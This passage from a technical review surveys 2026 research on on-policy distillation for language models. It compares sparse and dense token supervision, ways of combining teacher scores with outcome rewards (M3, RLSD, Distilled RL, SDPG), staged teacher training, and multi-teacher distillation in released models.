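Longer answers may explain some of these gains. Liu and colleagues found no consistent effect of sparsity on length across all their rules and pairs. But in four of the five pairs with instruction-tuned teachers, students trained on the highest and lowest tokens wrote answers 32% to 47% longer than fully distilled students. Some of the heavily penalized tokens ended the answer right after the result, and penalizing those would encourage a student to keep writing. In the remaining pair, the sparsely trained student wrote slightly shorter answers and still scored 1.4 points higher, so length can't explain all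 of the gains.

### Where sparse supervision failed

The choice of token mattered more in some pairs than in others. For the 1.7B base model, keeping only the highest-scoring token gave 1.7% and 2.9%, barely above the starting 1.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a small student can't absorb strong pushes toward many different behaviours. But size alone doesn't explain the failure, because the post-trained 1.7B model reached 28.6% and 29.0% with the same rule, above full distillation.

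When Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only two sparse rules roughly matched full distillation, one that kept the lowest-scoring token and one that kept the top and bottom 0.05%. The others brought no improvement. Results on programming problems were closer to those in mathematics. Liu and colleagues left out the Gemma and Mistral models because full distillation had not improved them. Sparse supervision has therefore worked mainly where dense supervision already did.

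PPO was a partial exception. Ordinary PPO failed with one version of the verl training library, while several sparse variants improved the model. With a newer version and the same settings, ordinary PPO worked, and it was better than the sparse variants at solving problems in few attempts. The original failure probably came from the software, so it is weak evidence that dense updates are harmful.

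GRPO and REINFORCE, an older method, both give every token in an answer the same score. Neither improved the model when only one or a few tokens were used for training, where a selected token's score is not specific to that token. In distillation, the signal for a selected token still reflects the teacher's assessment of that position in the answer. A signal therefore seems to be useful when it is specific to a position, even if it doesn't cover every position.

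A sparse update also carries information in the positions of the one or two tokens it uses. If the teacher picks the worst of 4,096 tokens, its position can carry up to 12 bits, compared with at most one bit from a pass/fail result. But the teacher has to score all 4,096 tokens to find it, so Liu and colleagues made the update sparse without reducing the compute needed to produce the feedback. Their method saves memory because the software needs to keep the student's probabilities over the 151,936-entry vocabulary at only one or two positions. The student still has to write just as many answers, and writing them takes most of the compute.

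None of the nine fully distilled students collapsed, so the comparison does not show whether sparse supervision prevents collapse. Sparse supervision might help with repetition, since a rule that keeps only extreme scores would ignore most repeated tokens. But it might make things worse if the extreme scores come from a difference in tokenization, as some did in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

### Why a few tokens can replace the rest

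Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, found that tokens in different parts of an answer push the model's weights in similar directions. They used the same DeepSeek-based student and JustRL teacher as Cui and colleagues. They sampled 64 answers to a single problem and trained on only the beginning of each, with cutoffs ranging from 128 to 7,168 tokens. Going beyond 1,024 tokens added little accuracy.

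The student may learn little from later tokens, or it may learn much the same thing from them as from earlier ones. To find out which, Yao and colleagues divided the first 4,096 tokens into four equal blocks and trained a separate copy of the student on each. Every copy closed about 92% of the gap in log-probabilities between student and teacher on its own block, and between 46% and 70% of the gap on blocks it had not trained on. The student could therefore learn from the later tokens, but it could also learn much of the same thing from other blocks.

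The gradients fit this explanation. Over 32 blocks of 128 tokens, the average cosine similarity between two blocks' gradients was 0.53 in mathematics and 0.68 in programming, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yao and colleagues then subtracted the average gradient to isolate what was particular to each block. Beyond 1,024 tokens, the remainders from two independent sets of answers to the same problem were nearly unrelated, with a similarity of 0.07. Some of the remainder may be useful correction for one specific answer, but it does not reliably recur during training.

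Because of this redundancy, stopping the student's output early can save compute. Yao and colleagues drew a random length limit for each batch, often short and occasionally the full 7,168 tokens. In mathematics, this matched full distillation with about 45% of the compute per update.

### Early tokens and late tokens

Results differ on how useful late tokens are. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, training on late blocks worked nearly as well as training on early ones. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that training on the last 30% of each answer barely improved the student, while training on the first 30% did as well as training on the whole answer. The student was Qwen3-0.6B and the teacher was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. As the student's text got longer, the teacher's chance of completing it correctly fell toward the student's own.

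The choice of teacher may explain the difference. JustRL was made by training the student itself, so it can probably still follow the student's reasoning after several thousand tokens. A larger, separately trained teacher may be unable to follow a weak student's reasoning once it has gone wrong. Li and colleagues saw a similar decline even with JustRL, but in much longer answers.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* proposes giving more weight to tokens that come before most of the disagreement:

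weight at token t = 1 + 0.5 · (1 − disagreement before t / disagreement in the whole answer)

Disagreement here means the sum of the absolute values of the advantages. The first token has a weight of 1.5, and a token that comes after 80% of the disagreement has a weight of 1.1. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 as the teacher and Qwen3-4B as the student, the weighting raised AIME 2025 accuracy by 6.9 points after ten steps but by only 1.7 points at the end of training, so it mostly made learning faster. In a separate comparison, it added 5.6 points, while a weight that fell only with position added less than one point. This suggests that the point where a teacher stops being useful differs from answer to answer.

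### Large disagreements are rarely the mistake

To check whether extreme tokens succeed because they mark the student's errors, Liu and colleagues read the tokens their two-token rule had selected early in one run. Most of the lowest-scoring ones were correct tokens that the teacher would have written differently, including ordinary words, notation and line breaks. Only a small share were real mathematical errors, such as giving 272 instead of 240 as the least common multiple of 15 and 16.

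*Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* (ICML 2026) reports the same pattern in self-distillation on programming tasks, where the teacher saw feedback on the failed attempt. In 45% to 71% of cases, the teacher and student disagreed most on a token unrelated to the program's logic, such as part of a comment. The token they disagreed on most was judged the main cause of the failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases.

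Replacing the student's token with the teacher's choice and letting the student continue from there fixed the program in 9.9% of attempts. Letting the teacher write the whole continuation raised this only to 13.3%, so this teacher usually failed even with the feedback. Changing a token can help even when the token isn't wrong, because a comment that states a different plan can affect the code after it.

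Some of the benefit may not depend on the teacher's judgment. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* finds substantial noise in teacher scores and attributes the gains mainly to making low-probability tokens rarer, which a model can do without a teacher. Similarly, in Ma's control run, a student improved by learning from a sharpened copy of itself.

### Measuring whether the teacher points toward success

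Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, measured directly whether a teacher's correction at each token makes a right answer more likely. They had the student continue many times from each possible next token and recorded how often it succeeded. With S(j) and T(j) for the student's and teacher's probabilities of token j, they compared two changes to the student's raw scores:

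ideal change = S(j) · (success rate after j − average success rate)

distillation change = S(j) · (ln(T(j)/S(j)) − average of ln(T/S))

Both averages use the student's probabilities. The alignment score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of changes, which ranges from +1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions.

Suppose the student is equally likely to add or multiply next, and it eventually succeeds 80% of the time after adding and 20% after multiplying. The ideal change to the scores is +0.15 for adding and −0.15 for multiplying. A teacher that gives adding a probability of 0.7 changes them by +0.21 and −0.21, so its alignment is +1. A teacher that gives multiplying the higher probability has an alignment of −1. With only two options, the alignment is always +1 or −1, even if the choice hardly affects success.

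Armandpour and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, and MMLU, a general knowledge test. They used eight teachers, including larger models and the student itself when shown worked solutions. On BoolQ, the average alignment was about 0.03 for both students, with a standard deviation of 0.83 to 0.91, so helpful and harmful corrections nearly cancelled out.

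The teacher's signal helped mostly on wrong answers. For Qwen3-1.7B on BoolQ, alignment averaged 0.058 on wrong answers and 0.001 on right ones. The pattern held for the other three combinations of model and test, although for Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU it was clear only after giving more weight to tokens that strongly affected success. When an answer is going well, there is little for the signal to correct, and the remaining differences between teacher and student are mostly in style.

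Armandpour and colleagues then kept only the tokens with positive alignment, about 52% of those measured. The average signal (alignment multiplied by how much the choice of token affects success) became 10 to 15 times stronger. This is an after-the-fact estimate, because the filter uses the success rates it is supposed to improve, and they did not train a model this way. The ratio also exaggerates the likely benefit. A teacher that pointed in random directions would produce an even larger ratio, because its average signal would be near zero before filtering and positive afterward.

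### Finding the useful tokens in advance

No one has yet found a reliable way to identify the helpful tokens before knowing how each choice turns out. The direct method required between 45,000 and 200,000 extra continuations per question, far too many for training. Measuring how much the teacher and student disagree takes much less compute. A correction requires disagreement, but disagreement doesn't show whether the correction is right, and the correlation between its size and alignment within an answer was below 0.05.

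A checker can at least identify the wrong answers, which is where teachers helped most. In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues got comparable results by training on only the lowest-scoring token of each wrong answer. Entropy, disagreement, position and the teacher's uncertainty can narrow the choice further. Jin and colleagues used the teacher's uncertainty to decide where to add forward KL. These signals are all indirect, so a selection rule based on them should have to beat a random sample of the same size. Across Liu and colleagues' nine pairs, keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens averaged 27.4%, compared with 24.8% for a random 0.1% of tokens, even though the random sample was usually larger.

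## Using both signals: in one loss, or one after the other

Training on both a checker's verdicts and a teacher's token scores could in principle be as fast as distillation and as reliable as training on outcome rewards. But in several experiments from 2026, simply adding the two losses did no better than the outcome reward alone. Methods that limit the teacher's role did better. The makers of several large released models mostly use the two signals at different stages.

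### Adding the two losses

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, studied the simplest combination:

total loss = (1 − α) · reward loss + α · distillation loss

The reward loss came from GRPO and the distillation loss from OPSD, the self-distillation method in which the teacher sees the solution. The default α of 0.5 weights the two losses equally, but their relative influence also depends on κ, the length of the reward gradient divided by that of the distillation gradient. Over 12 combinations of small models and datasets, the average κ ranged from about 1,400 to 12,700.

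For a small training step of size η, the distillation loss changes by roughly

−η · G² · [α + (1 − α) · κ · cos φ]

G is the length of the distillation gradient, and φ is the angle between the two gradients. The α in the brackets is the progress distillation makes by itself, and the other term is the side effect of the reward update. The distillation loss rises, even though training is supposed to lower it, when

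cos φ < −α / ((1 − α) · κ)

With α at 0.5 and κ at 1,000, the limit is −0.001, or an angle of 90.06 degrees, so even a very slight conflict between the two gradients is enough. In one set of reference runs with Qwen models, κ averaged between 3,400 and 4,000 and cos φ averaged −0.009. At those values, the reward update raises the distillation loss at least 30 times as much as the distillation update lowers it. Jiang and colleagues call this "magnitude drowning".

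The distillation loss can rise while the student solves more problems, if the student and teacher differ mostly in phrasing. The setup also contributed to the imbalance. The distillation loss was capped at 0.05 per token, and tokens above the cap add nothing to the gradient, so the student learned nothing from the tokens where it disagreed most with the teacher.

Raising α to compensate can leave the reward with almost no weight. The two weighted gradients have equal length when α = κ/(1 + κ). For a κ of 1,000, that makes α 0.999 and the reward's weight 0.001. When Jiang and colleagues tried GradNorm, an existing method for balancing losses automatically, it nearly switched off the outcome reward in this way, and the model earned less reward during training than with GRPO.

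### Tokens on which the signals disagree

GRPO moves the probability of every token in an answer in the same direction, while distillation raises some and lowers others. In the earlier example, the student gave the word "Wait" a probability of 0.20, and a teacher that had seen the solution gave it 0.02. If the answer is correct, the reward update makes "Wait" more likely and the distillation update makes it less likely. If the answer is wrong, the distillation update can reinforce a sensible token that the reward update penalizes.

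Jiang and colleagues detect such conflicts by computing each signal's gradient at a token and checking whether the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. The gradients conflicted on 37% to 46% of tokens, depending on the model and dataset, averaging about 41%. Conflicting and compatible tokens alternated within the same answer, so discarding whole answers would not separate the two kinds.

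The researchers also measured how a single update changed the probabilities of tokens the student had written in 30 correct answers. On the conflicting tokens, the reward update alone raised the average log-probability by 0.00073 and the distillation update alone raised it by 0.00003, while the combined update lowered it by 0.00024. The decrease appears to support the claim that conflicts suppress tokens from successful answers, but averaging two increases cannot produce a decrease. Something outside the theory, perhaps the way the optimizer rescales updates, must explain the result.

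### Collapse within 500 steps

In longer runs with Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K's school-level word problems, nearly every method failed. Jiang and colleagues counted a run as collapsed once its average reward had stayed below 0.05 for ten steps in a row.

| Method | Reward, steps 1–100 | Reward, steps 201–300 | Reward, steps 401–500 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 0.306 | 0.000 | 0.000 | step 50 |
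| GRPO and OPSD losses added | 0.859 | 0.114 | 0.001 | step 221 |
| The same, balanced by GradNorm | 0.877 | 0.868 | 0.000 | step 358 |
| GRPO alone | 0.840 | 0.809 | 0.075 | step 412 |
| Token mask (M3-Select) | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.810 | none |

GRPO, the added losses and the GradNorm version also collapsed within 500 steps with Qwen3-0.6B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

The proposed explanation is that repeated conflicts make the model's answers more alike until all the answers to a question get the same reward. GRPO's gradient for that question is then zero, and only the teacher's signal remains. If most of those answers are wrong, the model may never recover.

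GRPO had no teacher to conflict with, though, and it collapsed too. A signal that makes up a thousandth of the update also seems unlikely to do much damage while the reward gradient is active. Results on other datasets were mixed. Only GRPO collapsed on MATH, the competition problems, and only the combined loss collapsed on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. The experiments show that adding a teacher did not make training stable, but they are weak evidence that the teacher caused the instability.

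Jiang and colleagues found a rough danger threshold at a κ of about 5,000. In the run above, κ passed 5,000 near step 200, shortly before the collapse at step 221. The two combinations with the highest average κ, Llama on GSM8K and on SVAMP, ended with almost no reward when the losses were summed.

The threshold is less useful than this suggests. GRPO alone also earned almost no reward in those two Llama settings, so a high κ may indicate that reinforcement learning is already unstable in that setup. In a shorter run of Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, κ averaged only 3,404, which would not have been high enough to predict the later collapse. κ can also rise harmlessly, because the distillation gradient shrinks as the student approaches the teacher. Jiang and colleagues offer the threshold as a guide for choosing between their methods and say it is not a universal limit.

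### Masking the conflicts

Their remedy, M3, starts by rescaling each token's two signals to the same size. One version, M3-Select, then drops the teacher's signal wherever it conflicts with the reward. M3-Soft reduces the teacher's weight gradually instead:

teacher weight = w · σ(β · cos φₙ)

Here φₙ is the angle between the two gradients at token n, w is the maximum weight, and β sets how sharply the weight depends on agreement. Another version, M3-EG, takes a temporary step in the teacher's direction, computes the reward update there, then returns to the original position and applies only that update.

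M3-Select and M3-Soft avoided collapse in all the 500-step runs. M3-Soft matched or beat the best competing method in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, each method's best run and checkpoint were selected by test accuracy, and M3-Soft had extra settings to select from. Repeated runs supported some of the gains, but others were no larger than the differences between random seeds. With Llama on GSM8K, two of three M3-Soft runs collapsed at the standard learning rate, but neither of the two runs at a lower rate did.

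The mask may not have caused the improvement. On SVAMP with Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the more reliable gains came from setting w to 0.001 and β to 0.1. The teacher's weight then stays between 0.00047 and 0.00053 for every token, so the method barely uses the teacher and hardly distinguishes agreement from conflict. It still averaged 88.4% over three seeds, compared with 82.5% for GRPO's best run. Rescaling the reward signal probably accounts for most of that gain. The strict mask was often harmful in shorter runs. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 45.9% with the strict mask, compared with 72.6% with GRPO.

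### Letting the reward choose the direction

Another approach uses the two signals for different purposes. In RLSD, from *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the checker determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the teacher adjusts only the size of that change.

Yang and colleagues designed their method after studying why self-distillation deteriorates. Suppose a problem has two equally common solutions, and the teacher gives the next token "factor" a probability of 0.9 when shown one solution and 0.1 when shown the other. A student that sees neither solution does best by giving it 0.5, which leaves a forward KL of about 0.37 nats that further training can't remove. Yang and colleagues prove that the loss always contains such a remainder, equal to the mutual information between the next token and the hidden solution.

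The remainder does not affect the average gradient, but each training example still pulls the student toward 0.9 or 0.1. Over a finite run, these pulls may not cancel, and the model can start to memorize which solution belongs to which problem. The OPSD-trained model referred more and more often to a solution it could not see, once writing "the reference solution says" in its reasoning. Its accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps.

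Limiting the signal to fewer vocabulary tokens at each position did not stop this. The references became more frequent when training used only the teacher's most likely token than when it used the full distribution. They were least frequent with only the student's most likely token, but still increased. The content of the teacher's signal mattered more here than the number of tokens it covered.

RLSD starts from the GRPO advantage A for the whole answer and computes

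weight = (teacher probability / student probability)^(sign of A)

token advantage = A · [(1 − λ) + λ · weight]

The weight is limited to the range from 0.8 to 1.2, and λ controls how much the teacher counts. For a group of eight answers with two correct, A is +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. With λ at 0.5 and the teacher's probabilities from the earlier "Wait" example, the advantages are:

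| Token | Student | Teacher | Distillation alone | RLSD, correct answer | RLSD, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.47 | +1.90 | −0.52 |
| "Wait" | 0.20 | 0.02 | −2.30 | +1.56 | −0.64 |

Distillation alone discourages "Wait" even when the answer is right. RLSD reinforces it in a correct answer, only somewhat less than "So".

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which works with images and text, and tested it on five benchmarks.

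| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 51.49 |
| OPSD | 52.49 |
| SDPO | 52.74 |
| GRPO and OPSD losses added | 52.91 |
| GRPO | 53.86 |
| RLSD | 56.18 |

RLSD trained for 200 steps also outperformed GRPO trained for 400. Its teacher prompt needed only the final answer, while OPSD's included full solutions written by a larger model. RLSD updated the teacher to the student's weights every ten steps and kept it frozen in between, the schedule that worked best in the teacher experiments of *Denser ≠ Better*.

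The gain is surprisingly large given how little the teacher could affect training. The teacher could change an advantage by at most 10%, and λ fell from 0.5 to zero over the first 50 steps, after which the method was ordinary GRPO. The teacher's early influence might have improved the rest of training, but more runs with other models would be needed to rule out luck.

Results from other groups are mixed. In the GSM8K runs by Jiang and colleagues, RLSD collapsed at step 362, earlier than GRPO. Even when every token's advantage keeps its sign, changing the size of the individual contributions changes the direction of the overall update. Information from the hidden answer can still influence what the model learns this way, although the limits on the weights keep the effect small.

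### Using the teacher only on good answers

Distilled RL, the method in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, also multiplies GRPO's advantages by a ratio of teacher to student probabilities. Unlike RLSD, it uses a separate, stronger model as the teacher, and it treats wrong answers differently. In a wrong answer, the plain ratio would double the penalty on a token to which the teacher assigns twice the student's probability. RLSD avoids this by inverting the ratio, while Distilled RL sets the weight to 1. Without the weight of 1 for wrong answers, the average score fell by 8.81 points for Qwen3-4B and 6.39 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

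The method also rescales the weights within each correct answer. A teacher usually gives the student's text lower probabilities than the student does, so most of the ratios are below 1 and would weaken the reward for the whole answer. Dividing each ratio by the geometric mean of them all corrects this. For example, ratios of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.70, 1.12 and 1.27. This step added between 1 and 1.5 points.

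These are the averages over ten mathematics benchmarks, with a teacher that scored 59.0:

| Student | Before | Distillation | GRPO | Losses added | Distilled RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3 | 56.0 | 57.4 | 56.4 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.7 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 40.0 |

Adding the losses again did not clearly improve on GRPO, this time with a teacher that had no hidden solution. Distillation improved the students quickly and then stalled, and the combined runs declined late in training, while Distilled RL kept improving. Its pass@16 generally matched or exceeded GRPO's, so the gain in single-attempt accuracy did not come from an obvious loss of variety. GRPO still scored higher on one competition with Qwen3-4B, at 50.0% compared with 46.7%.

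An added distillation loss can still work if it is weak and applied selectively. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (SDPG; Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies self-distillation only to answers with a positive advantage. It raises the coefficient on the distillation loss to 0.001 over 50 steps, then lowers it to zero by step 400. It also uses a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point.

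With Qwen3-4B, SDPG ended at 38.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.8% for RLSD and 28.0% for GRPO. On AIME 2025, the better of SDPG's two versions reached 32.7%, compared with 30.0% for RLSD and 24.2% for GRPO. RLSD's entropy fell to nearly zero by step 250, while that version of SDPG kept much more variety in its next-token choices. Yang and colleagues had found that RLSD preserved more entropy than GRPO, but their runs stopped at step 200 and used a different model.

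SDPG's lead over GRPO is large but hard to interpret. SDPG's teacher saw solutions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GRPO did not use those solutions. Training answers were also limited to 4,096 tokens, and GRPO's answers were longer than SDPG's. If the tests had a similar limit, some of GRPO's answers may have been marked wrong only because they were cut off.

### Reward the teacher, then distil the student

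All these methods give both signals to the model that will eventually be used. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, asked whether a developer with a limited number of checkable problems should spend them on a larger model first. Their procedure has four stages:

1. Train the teacher with outcome rewards.
2. Train the student on the teacher's written answers with forward KL.
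3. Have the student write its own answers and distil the teacher's scores into it with reverse KL.
4. Optionally, train the student with outcome rewards.

The reasoning is that a stronger model learns more from pass/fail results because it succeeds more often, while a small model benefits more from being shown what the stronger model found. The second stage is a warm-up like the one that prevented the collapse when Qwen3-4B was the teacher.

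They tested this with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table leaves out the optional fourth stage.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9 | 19.8 | 17.1 |
| Distillation from the original 8B model | 71.5 | 15.0 | 10.6 |
| From the 8B model after supervised training | 76.9 | 22.1 | 17.6 |
| From the 8B model after outcome rewards | 79.3 | 25.2 | 20.2 |
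| From the 14B model after outcome rewards | 78.6 | 24.6 | 20.8 |
| From a 1.7B model after outcome rewards | 76.5 | 20.6 | 17.1 |

Before its own reinforcement learning, the same teacher produced a weaker student than GRPO did, and afterward a stronger one. The ranking was the same with Llama models, where a 70-billion-parameter teacher taught an 8-billion-parameter student. On MATH, the student scored 55.4% with the original teacher, 59.8% with GRPO alone and 62.1% with the trained teacher. On HumanEval, a programming test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 87.5%, 87.9% and 91.2% in the same three conditions.

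The latest version, from October 2026, removes the stages one at a time. On MATH, the student's score fell by 7.8 points without the teacher's reinforcement learning, by 1.7 without the warm-up, and by 3.3 when the student only imitated the teacher's written answers and skipped on-policy distillation. The teacher's quality therefore mattered more than how its knowledge reached the student.

Two rows of the table qualify the argument for staging. When the teacher was no larger than the student, staging scored only 0.6 points above GRPO on MATH, within the margin of error, so the benefit came from having a larger model find the solutions. Training the student with a teacher that had only imitated another model's solutions also beat running GRPO on the student, so outcome rewards are not the only way to prepare a teacher.

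The fourth stage helped when it used new problems. Xu and colleagues split the data in half, using one half for the first three stages and the other for the fourth, GRPO on the student. This last stage raised the student's MATH score by 3.1 points to 78.5%. In a similar experiment with the supervised 8B teacher, new problems raised the student from 74.3% to 77.2%, while repeating the old ones gave 74.0%. Using all the problems on the teacher and skipping the last stage gave 79.3%, slightly higher than splitting them, but the difference is too small to show which approach is better.

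Staging needs fewer checked problems but more compute. Direct GRPO took about 50 GPU-hours, and the route through the 8B teacher took about four times as many. With roughly the same extra compute, GRPO on the student reached only 76.1%, so training the small model for longer was not a substitute for staging. The error bars account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs. The largest student had 8 billion parameters.

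### Merging specialists into one released model

Several developers now use a larger version of this sequence to build general-purpose models. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced it as multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). After supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains separate specialists, each with rewards suited to its domain, such as mathematics or coding. A single student then writes answers to prompts from all the domains, and the specialist for each prompt's domain scores the student's tokens.

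MOPD avoids some of the difficulties of training one model on several subjects in turn. In *Denser ≠ Better*, a model lost mathematical skill while learning to use tools. With MOPD, the mathematics specialist can keep correcting the student while it learns from the others. Each specialist only has to be good at its own subject, and different teams can train them in parallel. Averaging the specialists' weights or fine-tuning a student on their written answers would be simpler, but neither would correct the mistakes the student makes in its own text.

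DeepSeek used the same order for DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek trained experts with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then combined them through on-policy distillation. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), it used more than ten teachers and compared the student's and teachers' probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which gives a more faithful estimate of reverse KL than scoring only the sampled token.

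For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA first trained the student with verifiable rewards on a wide mix of tasks while preparing more than ten specialists. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Training Recipe*, a distillation warm-up and two rounds of MOPD followed. The second round combined new and updated teachers with some from the first. Lambert says the latest GPT models also use MOPD.

These models mostly use sparse and dense feedback in turn rather than mixing them. Specialist models, which are allowed to become narrow, first search for solutions using outcome rewards. The student then learns what they found through per-token scoring. The tenfold saving that Qwen reported for distillation therefore applies only to the last stage.

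Adding teachers need not increase the compute needed for scoring. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into a 250-billion-parameter model, with exactly one teacher scoring each answer. The amount of text to score is therefore the same with twelve teachers as with two, although the teachers still have to be stored and loaded.

The recipes differ on the loss. Solar Open 2 uses only reverse KL in this stage, with no outcome reward, on the grounds that it concentrates the student on what the teacher is confident about. That is reasonable for copying a skill, but experiments by Jin and colleagues suggest it can also discard the teacher's uncertainty. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a newer model for engineering tasks with four teachers, uses forward KL over each teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups all other tokens into one extra category. If the teacher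 gives its top 32 a total probability of 0.98 and the student gives them 0.70, the extra category compares 0.02 with 0.30, so the loss accounts for the excess probability the student puts on tokens outside the list.

### Keeping the merged model stable

Including an earlier version of the student among the teachers can stabilize training. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* guide, the student from the first reinforcement learning stage also serves as the general teacher. At the start, teacher and student are the same model, so every token gets an advantage of zero. Once the student has changed, the teacher's scores pull it back toward the earlier version. On the general teacher's prompts, distillation therefore works like the per-token KL penalty in RLHF, but it still lets the student change in domains that have a specialist teacher.

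MiMo-V2.5, a later Xiaomi model that also handles images, does something similar. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes a frozen copy of the student that serves as an anchor on prompts where the other teachers would push it into unfamiliar territory. The model's training also adds an outcome reward to the distillation signal:

token advantage = distillation advantage + α · outcome advantage

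The outcome term lets the student exceed a teacher that is wrong or has stopped improving. Simply adding the two signals failed to beat GRPO in the smaller experiments, but that does not show it must fail for MiMo, whose teachers are specialists trained for the task rather than copies of the student that can see the solution. MiMo also differs from those experiments in the weight on the outcome term, the learning rate and the size of the models.

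The choice of teacher can decide whether the merge works at all. *MOPD* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the student. With teachers that came from the same starting model, training was smooth, and it made little difference whether the loss used only the sampled token or several of the most likely tokens. The mathematics teacher was then replaced with Qwen3-235B-A22B, which was stronger but had different habits. These are the two benchmark scores that fell most:

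| Mathematics teacher | Tokens compared at each position | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same origin as the student | Sampled token only | 51.5 | 65.3 |
| Same origin as the student | Several most likely tokens | 51.8 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Sampled token only | 45.6 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Several most likely tokens | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The last run, which used the denser comparison with an unrelated teacher, collapsed around step 18, although the same comparison did no harm with a related teacher. Scores on the other three benchmarks changed by at most about four points, so the damage was largely confined to the unsuitable teacher's domain. The two losses also differ in form, so density may not be the only reason their results differed. The same pipeline worked with related teachers on the full 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, where the student matched or beat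 the corresponding specialist on most benchmarks.
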